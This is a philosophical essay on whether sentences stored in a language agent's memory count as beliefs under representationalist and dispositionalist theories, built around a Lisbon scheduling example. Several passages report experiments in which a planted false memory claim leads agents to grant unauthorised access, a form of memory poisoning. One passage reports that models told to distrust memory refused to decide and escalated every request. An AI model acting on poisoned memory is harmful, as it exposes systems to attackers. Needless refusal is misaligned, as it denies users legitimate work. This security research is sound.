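# Is a Sentence in a Language Agent's Memory a Belief? Dispositionalist and Representationalist Answers

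## What does a language agent store, and what do the two theories say a belief is?

A language agent is a computer program that uses a large language model to choose its actions. The model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue almost any passage. This lets it answer questions, write code or draft a plan. By itself, the model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the program around it adds a memory store. The store consists of files or database records, largely in ordinary sentences, that the agent writes during one task and reads during another.

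Those sentences look much like beliefs. Someone who hears that an office closes on Fridays, and from then on books no Friday meetings there, believes that it closes on Fridays. An agent with that sentence in its store may behave the same way. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) identify having such a sentence in store as the best candidate for believing what it says. Whether it is believing depends on what a belief is. According to representationalism, a belief is something inside the believer that plays a certain role. According to dispositionalism, to believe something is for the whole creature to be disposed to act, reason and react in certain ways.

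### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a scheduling agent books meetings for a company with an office in Lisbon. One Monday, a colleague tells it that the Lisbon office will be closed on Fridays from now on. This message is the observation that starts the cycle. The program passes the message to the model with some general instructions, and the model's output includes a request to save the sentence "The Lisbon office is closed on Fridays." The program adds the sentence to a file, and the conversation ends.

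Ten days later, somebody asks for a budget review in Lisbon towards the end of the week, which the agent receives as a new observation. In the retrieval step, the program searches the store, or the model outputs a command to open a file, and some of the notes go into the context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The context now holds the instructions, the request and the sentence about Fridays. The agent acts when the program executes the model's next output, such as a calendar command for Thursday at ten. The result, a confirmation or an error message, becomes the next observation.

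The model only produces text, so it cannot open its memory files itself. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a documentation page for developers who build on its Claude models, says that Claude requests file operations and the developer's application carries them out. In the page's example, a user wants help with a customer service ticket. The model first requests a listing of its memory directory, and the application returns the names of two files. The model then requests the one on customer service guidelines and receives text that includes an instruction to address customers by their first name. It starts on the reply only after receiving this text.

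Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, puts the cycle into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

In the first equation, $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $M_t$ is the whole store, $R$ is retrieval and $g_t$ is the agent's current goals. The model $\pi$, with weights $\theta$, turns these into an action $a_t$. In the second equation, which covers writing to the store, an update procedure $U$ produces the store's next state from its current state, the input, the action, the environment's feedback $o_t$ and any reward signal $r_t$.

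The retrieval term $R(M_t, x_t)$ matters most for the question about belief, because the model receives only what retrieval returns. That may be everything in a small store, but it is a small part of a large one. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between the full repository and the part of it that reaches the model at a given moment. A note can therefore exist for months without affecting any output. The update procedure matters too. As Du describes it, a well-designed $U$ summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes, as well as adding new notes. $U$ may therefore reword or delete a note about Lisbon even though nobody has told the agent anything new about the city.

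### Weights, context and store

Information can sit in three places in such a system, and they behave very differently when a session ends.

The weights are the numbers that training fixed. They store what the model learned before deployment, such as that Lisbon is in Portugal and that offices tend to close at weekends. They stay the same while the agent works and are the same for every user. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that changing even one fact in the weights takes retraining or special editing techniques, with a risk of side effects on the model's other abilities. Nobody can simply look up a fact in the weights either, because what the model learned is spread over billions of them.

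The context, by contrast, is readable by anyone, changes at every step, and has a limited size. It is also temporary. Anthropic says that each session of Claude Code, its programming agent, starts with a fresh context. When a developer switches on the memory tool, the system gives the model an instruction to assume that its context might vanish at any moment, along with any progress not saved in the files.

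The store is separate from both the weights and the context. It lasts beyond the session, as the weights do, and people can read and edit it, as they can the context. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. The sentence about Lisbon can also remain in the store when no record is left of the colleague who supplied it.

When the scheduling agent closes its session, it loses the context, including any copy of the note about Fridays that was in it. The weights don't change, and the store keeps its own copy of the note and whatever the session added. The weights may contain information that conflicts with the note, and neither rewriting the file nor ending the session will change that.

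### From Smallville to current agents

The design that shaped the philosophical discussion comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which describes a simulated town called Smallville with twenty-five characters, each run by a language agent built on the model then behind ChatGPT. The program split a one-paragraph description of each character at the semicolons and stored each piece as a separate memory. One of the pharmacist John Lin's initial memories, for example, was that he knew the family of his colleague Tom Moreno "somewhat well".

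From then on, everything a character perceived went into a "memory stream", a list in which each entry had a description in plain English and the times it was created and last accessed. Many entries were ordinary, such as "The refrigerator is empty." The full stream was too long for the context, so a retrieval function selected entries by how recent, important and relevant they were.

The agents also wrote down conclusions, which Park and colleagues call reflections. The model rated each new event for importance. When the ratings of the latest events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times in a simulated day, the program gave the model the hundred most recent entries and asked what questions it could answer from them. The program then retrieved further entries for each question and asked the model for insights, with the numbers of the entries that supported them. One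 insight was that the student Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The program saved the reflections in the stream, where later reflections could build on them.

The program stored plans there as well. The model drafted each day in five to eight chunks, then broke these down into hours and then into stretches of five to fifteen minutes. At each time step the program recorded what the character perceived and prompted the model to decide whether the character should continue with the plan or react. Without planning, when the model had only Klaus's background and the time of day to go on, it had him eat lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one. Smallville's most famous episode began with a single stored intention, to throw a Valentine's Day party, which the researchers gave to the café owner Isabella Rodriguez. Two simulated days later, after much inviting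 and decorating, five characters turned up at the right time.

The agents stored observations, conclusions and intentions in one list, all in the same sort of sentence. Park and colleagues compared their agents to animated Disney characters and wrote that the agents' behaviour does not imply genuine agency.

Agents of 2025 and 2026 still write things down, but in more varied forms. Some edit their own note files. A Claude model, for example, can use the memory tool to have files created, rewritten, renamed and deleted. Claude Code also writes notes for itself, though according to Anthropic only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them enter the context when a session opens. Mem0 and other systems extract single facts from a conversation and later merge or drop them, as Zhou and colleagues report. Rolling summaries periodically condense the older part of a history. Du warns that this gradually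 loses rare details. An instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly may survive one round of summarising but be gone by the third. Knowledge graphs store entities and the relations between them, such as (the Lisbon office, closed on, Friday), so that a program can query the relation itself instead of looking for text that resembles the question. Most production systems combine several of these methods.

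What writes the notes has also changed. When ChatGPT first got a memory in 2024, it saved something mainly in response to a strong cue, such as a user's request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the replacement, a background process that writes the memory from past chats and, once the trip is over, revises the entry to say that the user went to Singapore in July 2026. Several agents can also share a store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes such stores, with a log of the agent and session each memory came from and a way to restore earlier versions. An agent's store may therefore contain sentences that another agent wrote.

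### Two theories of belief

Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than most people do. In everyday English, "I believe" often signals either doubt or religious conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that in philosophy, belief is the attitude a person has whenever they take something to be the case. Most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk. What the person takes to be the case is a proposition, usually written as P, which different sentences in different languages can express.

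Representationalism is the view that to believe P is to have a representation with the content P that plays the causal role of a belief. In the encyclopedia's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and stores a representation of this fact in memory. Some days later, Kai recalls it while watching a video about molluscs with their daughter and tells her about it. On this view, the belief is the stored representation or, put another way, the state of having it stored.

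The causal role matters as much as the representation, because someone who merely hopes that P, or supposes it for the sake of argument, also represents P. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science breaks the role into three parts: what typically causes a belief (mostly evidence), what actions the belief causes, and how it interacts with other mental states, for example as a fixed point in reasoning. Philosophers sometimes speak of a metaphorical "belief box" that holds the representations with this role. The best-known version of the theory is Jerry Fodor's. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sets it out, an organism has an attitude such as belief towards P if and only if it stands in a certain computational relation to a mental representation that means that P. Fodor also thought that these representations are sentences in an inner language of thought,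 but some representationalists think they are more like maps.

Dispositionalism is the view that to believe P is to be disposed to act, infer and (on some versions) feel as a believer in P characteristically would. Eric Schwitzgebel, its most prominent current defender, gives an example in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022). Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to go to the fridge when they want one, and to feel surprise if they find none. The dispositions people ordinarily associate with a belief make up its dispositional stereotype, and to have the belief is to match the stereotype. No particular inner item has to be responsible for these dispositions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares beliefs to personality traits, since a person can be extraverted without any single inner state making them so.

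Both dispositionalists and representationalists can accept that people have representations in their heads and that beliefs affect behaviour. They disagree about whether something is a belief because of the representation or because of its effects on behaviour. In a thought experiment from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an alien called Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a party activist, though nobody knows what goes on inside his head. It still seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, and a dispositionalist can say so without scanning his head. A representationalist would count his behaviour as evidence, possibly very good evidence, but would say that whether he has the belief depends on what is inside his head.

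A language agent presents the reverse of Rudolfo's case. Part of its internal state is visible, since anyone with access to the store can read "The Lisbon office is closed on Fridays". Somebody would still have to find out what the agent would do about a Friday meeting across the range of requests it might receive.

One more distinction cuts across both theories. Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. Now and then he sees one and the thought comes to the front of his mind, and at that moment his belief is occurrent. The rest of the time, when he is asleep or doing his accounts, he still believes it, and his belief is a standing one. Nearly everything a person believes is standing at any given moment. (Many philosophers say "dispositional belief" for standing belief, which is unfortunate, since representationalists accept standing beliefs too.)

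For representationalists, a standing belief is a stored representation that becomes occurrent when the person retrieves it for use in reasoning or planning. On this view, a note in a language agent's store would be a standing belief, but its presence in the context would not be enough to make it occurrent, because a sentence can enter a crowded context without affecting the output. A strict dispositionalist cannot accept this account. If believing is having a pattern of dispositions, then Harry's passing thought about the tie manifests his belief, and it may be a mistake to call the thought itself a belief.

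### Five cases from Lisbon

In people, the stored item and the behaviour usually go together, so the two theories rarely give different answers about a particular person. In the scheduling agent, they can fail to go together in several ways. In the first four cases below, the agent's store contains this exact sentence: "The Lisbon office is closed on Fridays."

- **Case A.** The agent retrieves the note and acts on it. Somebody wants a meeting in Lisbon late in the week, and the agent offers Thursday.
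- **Case B.** The agent never retrieves the note. Perhaps nobody asks about Lisbon. Or people do ask, and each time the search brings up other notes instead.
- **Case C.** The agent recites the note but does not act on it. A user asks whether Lisbon is open on Fridays, and the agent replies that it is closed. An hour later another user wants a slot for a budget review there, and the agent books Friday at ten.
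- **Case D.** The note has a rival. This may be a second note, from another colleague or an earlier month, to the effect that Lisbon is open from Monday to Friday. Or the rival may be in the weights, because the model has learned from its training text that offices in Portugal ordinarily work a five-day week.
- **Case E.** There is no note. Nothing in the store mentions Fridays in Lisbon, yet over dozens of requests the agent never puts a Lisbon meeting on a Friday, and when someone proposes one it suggests Thursday.

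## Does representationalism make every stored sentence a belief?

The scheduling agent's memory contains the same sentence in Cases A to D. If that is enough for belief, the agent believes in all four cases that the Lisbon office is closed on Fridays, even in Case C, where it books a Friday meeting. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini come close to this position. They review the main theories of belief, starting with those that require the least of a believer's inner workings, and find it "hard to resist the conclusion" that language agents have beliefs by representationalism's standard too.

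Their argument uses three conditions from Jerry Fodor's book *Psychosemantics* (1987). According to Fodor, a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires if it postulates states that

1. are semantically evaluable, which for a belief means that it can be true or false;
2. have causal powers; and
3. largely obey the generalisations that people rely on when they explain one another's behaviour by what they believe and want.

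The memories of the Smallville characters were English sentences, which can be true or false. Whether a sentence was in a character's memory stream affected what the character did. An observer could work out what a character was likely to do from the facts and goals in its files. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that such agents even fit Fodor's language of thought hypothesis: "their language of thought is English".

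### Fodor's conditions and the Lisbon note

The Lisbon note is semantically evaluable because it is true if the office is closed on Fridays and false if it isn't. But a note such as "She prefers the later slot" is neither true nor false until somebody settles who she is and which slots she had to choose from. A program that cuts conversations into single sentences can easily produce notes like that. Even the Lisbon note depends on something outside the file, since nothing in the file specifies which company's office the note is about.

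For a representationalist to count a note as a belief, the note must have its effects because of what it means. A retrieved note does have causal powers, since the program joins it to the question, as *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) describes, and feeds the model the whole text. But a note's length has causal powers too, because a long note can push others out of the context.

There is some evidence that stored notes guide an agent's decisions as beliefs would. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested agents that decide what each user of a computer system may do. A memory product had stored the false claim that a user called Alice was an admin, when she was really a viewer. The agents granted her every request open to a viewer, an editor or an admin, and refused only those reserved for an owner, who ranks above an admin. Someone who believed Alice was an admin would have made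 the same decisions.

The form of a note matters as well as its meaning, which supports the comparison with a language of thought. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) cite an old experiment in which people sorted playing cards. Those asked to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than those asked to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, although the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that people's beliefs about their task are structured like sentences, with parts such as "non-" that take effort to process. Notes have such a structure too. A keyword search for "Lisbon" will find "The Lisbon office is closed on Fridays" and miss "Our office in the Portuguese capital does not open on Fridays", so two notes with the same content can have different effects.

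The generalisations of everyday psychology take more checking. One is that people who want something, and believe that a certain action will get it for them, tend to take that action. Another is that people who believe two things tend to draw the obvious conclusion from them. In Case A the agent conforms to the first, since it wants a time when people can meet and offers Thursday. To conform to the second, it should conclude, if somebody asks about Friday the 11th, that the office will be closed that day. In Case C the agent's booking conflicts with what it told another user an hour earlier. Fodor only requires the generalisations to be largely true, and people break them too, so one lapse doesn't show that the agent lacks the belief. But finding out how often the agent conforms requires looking at its behaviour over many requests, and reading the file isn't enough.

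Another problem is that Fodor uses the conditions to pick out theories that posit beliefs and desires, whereas the argument about notes needs them to show that each note is a belief. Suppose nine in ten of an agent's notes guide its behaviour as beliefs would. The generalisations are then largely true of its notes, and the agent has beliefs, but the remaining notes may still be records that have no effect on its behaviour. So if the argument works, it shows that language agents have beliefs and that their notes are good candidates, but not that every note is a belief.

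Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more guarded in a related paper, *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, where they write that agents "function as though they have desires and beliefs", which is all that an argument about safety requires. On Fodor's conditions, the difference between functioning this way and having beliefs is small, because a system that does so through states that are true or false and have effects already has beliefs.

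### The belief box

A scheduling agent's store will contain more than flat statements of fact. Alongside the Lisbon note it might hold these:

- "Arrange the budget review before the end of the month."
- "Marta thinks the Lisbon office is closed on Fridays."
- "For the draft rota, assume the Lisbon office is closed on Fridays."
- "The Lisbon office might be closed on Fridays."

Any of them can affect what the agent does. The notes about Marta and the draft rota contain the original sentence word for word. Yet an agent that had only those two notes would not thereby believe that the office is closed on Fridays, though it might believe that Marta thinks so.

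The budget review requires a different kind of memory. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that most research on agent memory concerns the past, whereas assigned work also needs what psychologists call prospective memory. This is memory for an intention, which a later event has to bring to mind because nobody will ask about it. A note on how budget reviews usually go cannot replace a record that this user is still waiting for one.

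Stephen Schiffer introduced the metaphor of the belief box in 1981, and Fodor developed it, to make sense of the difference between attitudes such as belief and hope. Someone who believes that tigers have stripes and someone who only hopes so have the same inner representation but are related to it in different ways. In the metaphor, each relation is a different box that holds the representation.

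Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum dislike the "belief box" metaphor because a box suggests a place. They argue that the metaphor, properly understood, makes "no claims about storage whatsoever". They do think minds store beliefs, as literally as computers store data. But a mind could keep its beliefs together, scatter them, or mix them with its hopes, and they would still be beliefs. Moore (2021), who defends representationalism in the thesis *Belief and Cognitive Science*, likewise requires only that a belief be a state with the right functional role, somewhere in the brain and in some format.

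In Smallville, observations, conclusions and plans all went into one list, the memory stream, so being in that list cannot be what makes some of the entries beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that the program gives each kind of entry its role by fixing how the model processes it. For desires, though, they also rely on the wording. They suggest that the best candidate for desiring P is a stored sentence of the form "You desire that P".

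For a follower of Fodor, that is an odd candidate for a desire. On Fodor's picture, to want a party is to stand in the desire relation to a representation of the party. A sentence stating that one wants a party looks more like a belief about one's own desires, and people can be wrong about what they desire. The party is one of Isabella's goals in Smallville because the program fed the sentence into her planning, where it led to invitations and decorations. If the program had filed the same sentence under biographical details and never used it in planning, it would only have described her. The words "You desire that" were useful because they helped the model treat the sentence as a goal.

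### What marks a note as believed

In many memory systems, the model has little besides a stored sentence's wording to tell it whether the sentence is a fact or an opinion. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) compares eight earlier systems, including Mem0, and finds none that separates the two.

Whether a model acts on a stored claim can depend heavily on how confidently the claim is phrased, and much less on where it is said to come from. Kwon gave five models the false claim about Alice in seven versions. With "Alice's clearance is admin", all five wrongly granted access at a rate of 81 per cent, though the mix of requests largely fixed that figure in advance. Attributing the claim to an unnamed user made little difference on four of the models, and attributing it to a "system of record" made no difference on any. But when the note said that Alice was *probably*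 an admin, the rate fell to zero on two Claude models and to between 24 and 40 per cent on the others. When the note said that "a user thinks" she was an admin, the rate was zero on all five.

A hedge inside the sentence also worked better than a label attached to it. In Kwon's multi-step version of the task, a tag marking Alice's rank as an old and unreconciled record made no difference to two of the models. An explicit instruction to distrust the memory had too much effect. With it, all five models refused to decide and escalated every request, though the memory they were given was correct.

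Some designers have therefore built the distinction into the store. Hindsight, the system that Latimer and colleagues propose, has separate compartments for facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, summaries of people and things, and opinions. Only the opinions carry a confidence score. For example, the opinion that Python is better for data science because of libraries like pandas has a confidence of 0.85. Latimer and colleagues call these opinions beliefs, using the word in its everyday sense for something one is less than sure of. In the philosophers' sense, the entry "Alice works at Google" in the world compartment is just as good a candidate for the belief box, since the agent takes it to be the case.

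A compartment matters only if the program treats its contents differently. Hindsight's program does so to some extent. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), its reflection component goes through opinions and summaries before raw facts, and stores the new opinions it forms.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, are stricter. Their system, MemIR, stores verbatim passages, search cues and claims as separate types, and only claims count as true or false. Each claim must point to a passage that supports it. The program discards any search result that has no claim attached, so a passage can reach the model that writes the answer only through a claim. On test questions that involved resolving contradictions, MemIR scored 32 out of 100, and the best comparison system scored 21. Neither score is high,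 but the separation seems to help.

MemIR comes closer than Hindsight to what Schiffer and Fodor had in mind, because its types are rules about use. But a model still has to write the claims. If Marta says that Lisbon is closed on Fridays, the model has to decide whether her message supports the claim that it is closed then or only the claim that she said so.

For a representationalist, a note is believed when the system relies on it as a premise. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) says that a memory can support a claim, shape a plan, supply a value for a command, or update another memory. A note that the agent uses in these ways without further checks plausibly plays the role of a belief, whatever its label. The note "For the draft rota, assume the Lisbon office is closed on Fridays" does not play that role if the agent uses it only for the draft rota, but it begins to if the agent starts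 turning down real meetings because of it.

### Testing notes by the laws of human belief

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want a more exact account of the role than common sense provides. They are psychofunctionalists, which means that they leave it to cognitive science to discover which relation to a representation is belief. The relation is the one that obeys the laws psychologists find for how people acquire, store and change their beliefs. (They also use these laws against dispositionalism, which they think cannot explain them.)

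Their law of acquisition is that people accept things automatically, sometimes even when they consciously reject them. Some memory products do something similar. When Kwon gave Mem0 and LangMem a hedged remark about Alice's promotion, both stored it as a confident statement every time. This can cause trouble even when no one has planted a false claim. In one test, Alice really had been an admin but lost the role in a session the agent never saw. Both products kept an unqualified statement of her promotion, and the agent granted roughly seven in ten of her later requests.

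This is probably not the same law. Automatic acceptance is supposed to be a fixed feature of human minds, while in agents it depends on which product a developer installs. A comparison store that kept every remark verbatim never turned a hedge into a fact. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) mentions newer systems, ConsistencyGate and MemTxn, that control whether a proposed memory enters the store. The models also don't seem to accept whatever they read, since four of Kwon's five gave no weight to "rumor has it".

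The laws of storage also give a mixed result. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, human beliefs are fragmented, meaning that the mind keeps them in separate groups that need not agree. Agent memory is often fragmented by design. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) lists Mem0 and Hindsight as keeping a separate store for each user, and ByteRover as keeping one for each project. An agent may therefore have a note in one user's store that Lisbon is closed on Fridays and a contrary note in another's. This fits the law well, although which store the agent uses depends on which user is logged in.

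Human beliefs are also supposed to grow stronger over time if left alone, but a sentence in a file doesn't. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum mention the "sleeper effect", in which a claim that someone rejected because of its source gains strength as the person stops associating it with that source. Agents can end up in a similar position because, according to *Agent Zero Memory*, Mem0 loses the record of a fact's source when it updates the fact. But this loss happens in a single rewrite rather than over time.

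The best-known law of change is cognitive dissonance. In a 1959 experiment, people spent a long time turning knobs for no purpose and then agreed to tell the next participant that it had been fun. Those paid one dollar for the lie later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid twenty. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum favour the explanation that one dollar, unlike twenty, wasn't a good enough reason to lie. On this account, the participants who were paid one dollar believed that they were decent people, felt uncomfortable about lying, and got rid of the discomfort by coming to believe that the task was fun.

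Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, ran versions of this and two other classic experiments on simulated participants, using Google's Gemma 2 model. Some participants had an extra component that looked for conflicts among the character's attitudes, beliefs and behaviour, chose a way to resolve them and wrote the result to memory. These participants changed their attitudes much as people do, after a good deal of tuning by hand. Participants without any added reasoning steps never changed theirs, so having a memory was not enough to produce the effect. A third kind of participant, which inferred its attitudes from its own behaviour, also showed the effect, which means the effect did not require dissonance.

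A bare model can behave differently. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him as a leader. They told it to ignore the essay, but its ratings still moved towards the view it had just written. Ratings after favourable and unfavourable essays differed by about 3.2 standard deviations when the researchers ordered a particular essay and 4.2 when they told the model it could choose. Lehr and colleagues accept that favourable words in the context might lead to more favourable words, but argue that this wouldn't explain why choice made a difference. Either way, the essay was in the context when the model gave its ratings. Once the session ends, no trace of the shift remains unless something writes it to the store, so we can learn little about notes from this result.

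Notes thus do well on fragmentation, but on the rest they either do poorly or the result depends on the product. A strict psychofunctionalist should probably conclude that notes aren't beliefs, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that psychofunctionalism may have this result. They also mention the standard objection, which goes back to the philosopher Ned Block, that the theory is chauvinistic because it denies mental states to anything that works differently from a human being.

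The complaint seems right about belief. Suppose that Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, weighed every claim before accepting it, kept all his opinions consistent and felt no discomfort on learning that he was wrong. He would fail every part of the test, yet we would naturally say that he has beliefs and maintains them better than most people do. Conversely, a developer could give the scheduling agent the dissonance component that Matyas and colleagues built. The agent would then come closer to passing, but it would be no better at keeping track of the Lisbon office's opening hours.

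A psychofunctionalist can reply that "belief" names a human kind of state, and that Rudolfo and the agent have something else that does a similar job. This reply is consistent, but it changes the question, because someone who asks whether the agent believes the office is closed usually wants to know whether it has a state that does that job.

Some ways of specifying that job are less demanding. David Lewis's functionalism takes the role from common-sense platitudes, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think notes satisfy it more or less directly, because people designed them to work as the platitudes describe. One feature in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's own account also looks general enough to apply to aliens and machines. They call it inferential promiscuity, the readiness of beliefs to combine with one another to yield new conclusions, and they think there is arguably no better candidate for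 an essential feature of belief. The Lisbon note can combine in this way with a calendar, a list of public holidays or a rule about who must attend, provided the program has put both into the context.

### A store that reverses its sentences

The discussion so far has assumed that a note means what an English speaker would take it to mean. A reader questioned this assumption with a deliberately perverse example in an online discussion of an early version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper on existential risk. BabyAGI, an early language agent, keeps a queue of tasks. If somebody wrapped the queue in a small function that stored the opposite of every task it received, and returned the opposite of what it had stored when the agent consulted the queue, the agent would work exactly as before. But anyone who opened the file would find a list of things that the agent was not going to do.

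The same trick works on the scheduling agent. A colleague reports that the Lisbon office is closed on Fridays, and the function stores "The Lisbon office is open on Fridays." Ten days later the function reverses the sentence's meaning again, the model receives the original version, and the agent offers Thursday. If the agent has a belief about Fridays, it is surely that the office is closed, but the sentence in its store is the false claim that the office is open.

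Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that they had meant that each architecture fixes the role of its own stored text in a way that makes the text fairly easy to interpret, not that every architecture gives stored text the same role. If the store contains "Do not write a poem about existential risk" and the program negates it on reading, the agent's plan is to write the poem. They wrote that what matters is that one can recover from any language agent's architecture a "translation function" that gives the meanings of its stored sentences.

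This reply works as a defence of representationalism, because the theory requires a representation with the right content but doesn't require that content to be obvious. However, it gives up much of what made notes attractive as beliefs, since we can no longer tell what an agent believes from its files without also knowing how its program uses them. This applies even to an ordinary agent, whose notes mean what they seem to mean only because its program uses them in the ordinary way. The reply also weakens the claim that an agent's language of thought is English, because the reversing agent's stored sentences have English words and grammar but the truth conditions of their opposites.

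The function in the example is a few lines of code that anyone can inspect. The model is also part of the architecture, but nobody can read its contribution in the same way. Kwon found that most of the models ignored the word "reportedly". They treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" much like "Alice is an admin", although a careful human reader would distinguish the two. The word "probably" always stopped the Claude models but stopped the others only some of the time. So the same note can play different roles with different models, and a developer who replaces the model may change what the agent believes without editing the store. The translation function may still exist in such cases, but finding it takes experiments.

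Translation also needs limits. If we could assign each sentence whatever content would make sense of what the agent did next, we could make any file fit any behaviour, and the representations would explain nothing. A translation is worth having only if it is reasonably simple and works the same way for new notes as for old ones. The rule "reverse every sentence" meets this standard, but a list of special meanings drawn up one by one after the fact does not.

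### Derived and original meaning

If the English meaning of the reversing agent's note isn't what counts, perhaps notes have meaning only for the people who read them. Philosophers distinguish derived from original meaning. The word "milk" on a shopping list has derived meaning, because it means milk only as a result of how people use it. A person's thought about milk seems to have original meaning, which doesn't depend on a reader. Fodor's inner sentences must have original meaning too. If they needed somebody inside the head to understand them, that somebody would also need inner sentences, and the explanation would never end.

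A note means something for the agent as well as for human readers, in the sense that it would guide the agent in the way its content makes appropriate even with nobody there to interpret it. If everyone who could read English vanished tonight, the scheduling agent would still keep Lisbon meetings off Fridays tomorrow.

But the note does so only because the model reads it, which makes it look more like the shopping list than like one of Fodor's inner sentences. Whether the system has any original meaning depends on what happens inside the model when it processes the words. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider several theories on which an inner state represents something by carrying information about it, standing in the right causal relation to it, having a structure that mirrors it or having the function of tracking it. Drawing on research into the internal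 workings of language models, they argue that the models meet key conditions of each theory. They are less confident that models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require, and they call the evidence on the whole question inconclusive.

If the agent's model has meaningful representations of its own, a stored note about Lisbon can get its meaning from them, much as a diary entry gets its meaning from the person who wrote it and will read it again. If not, the note gets its meaning from the English speakers whose text trained the model, and the agent is following marks that only people understand.

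Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have their own test for whether an agent's mental states could be its own. A marionette may move exactly as a believer would, but it believes nothing, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. The Lisbon note passes this test because the colleague who supplied it was thinking about the office's opening hours, and nobody had a view about when to hold the budget review until the agent proposed Thursday. Notes would fail the test if an administrator wrote a new one before each request in order to bring about a particular booking. The agent would retrieve those notes and act on them in the same way, but the thinking behind each booking would be the administrator's.

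## What would the agent have to be disposed to do?

For a dispositionalist, it doesn't matter who wrote the Lisbon note or where its words get their meaning, unless this affects what the agent does. A dispositionalist would find out whether the agent believes that the office is closed on Fridays by giving it work and watching what it does. Versions of the theory differ on what to watch for and on whether a believer has to feel anything. The second question matters a great deal for machines.

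### Acting as if the office were closed

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote two definitions of belief that mention only desires and actions. For Robert Stalnaker (1984), a believer in P is disposed to do what would generally get it what it wants in a world where P and the rest of its beliefs were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus (1990) similarly defines a believer in P as disposed to act as if P were the case, given its desires, needs and surroundings.

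Suppose the scheduling agent's aim is a meeting that everyone can attend. If the Lisbon office is closed on Fridays, offering Thursday serves that aim, so Case A fits Stalnaker's definition. But Thursday would work just as well if the office were open all week, and an agent with no information about Fridays might offer it too. A more revealing test is a request where Friday is the only day that suits everyone else. Booking that Friday serves the aim only if the office is open. An agent that declines and reports that there is no slot that week is acting as if the office were closed.

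Even then, what the agent does depends on what it wants. An agent that wanted to keep Friday afternoons free would also decline, whatever it believed about Lisbon. An agent that wanted the budget review to fail might book the Friday *because* the office is closed. Stalnaker similarly defines desiring P as being disposed to do what would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs were true. A single action therefore cannot settle what an agent believes or wants, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that a dispositionalist must look at all of the agent's behavioural dispositions together.

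Testing for this disposition means varying the agent's aim as well as the facts. One user might ask for a meeting at the Lisbon office, while another wants an electrician to cut the power there on a weekday when the building is empty. If the agent avoids Friday for the meeting but picks it for the electrician, a belief that the office is closed on Fridays explains both choices, but a simple preference for or against Fridays doesn't.

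Stalnaker's view is close to behaviourism, the view that beliefs consist only of dispositions to behave. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that he and others like him also include dispositions to enter other mental states, such as drawing a conclusion, though Stalnaker identifies those states by how they help to explain behaviour. They call a dispositionalist theory *wide* if it includes conscious experience and *narrow* if it doesn't.

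Narrow dispositionalism sets a low bar for belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on Stalnaker's or Marcus's definition, a simple program that has learned by trial and error could have beliefs without ever producing a sentence, so long as it responded to changes around it in ways that served its goal. Interpretationism, a neighbouring theory, is about as permissive. Daniel Dennett, one of its main defenders, counts as a believer any system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He excludes thermometers by adding that treating the system this way must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. The scheduling agent easily meets this condition, because anyone who knows what its users want and what its colleagues told it about Lisbon can make a good guess at its bookings. Nobody could predict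 them from a description of its circuits.

### The stereotype and its exceptions

Schwitzgebel's theory includes more dispositions than Stalnaker's and is looser about how many of them a believer needs. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), he explains a disposition by a conditional: if a certain trigger occurs, the thing will respond, or is likely to respond, in a certain way. Salt is disposed to dissolve because it will dissolve if someone puts it in water. A belief's stereotype is an open-ended set of dispositions of three kinds. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to offer one to a thirsty guest (behavioural), to conclude that there is beer in the house (cognitive), and to say silently to themselves that there's beer in the fridge (phenomenal, meaning it concerns conscious experience).

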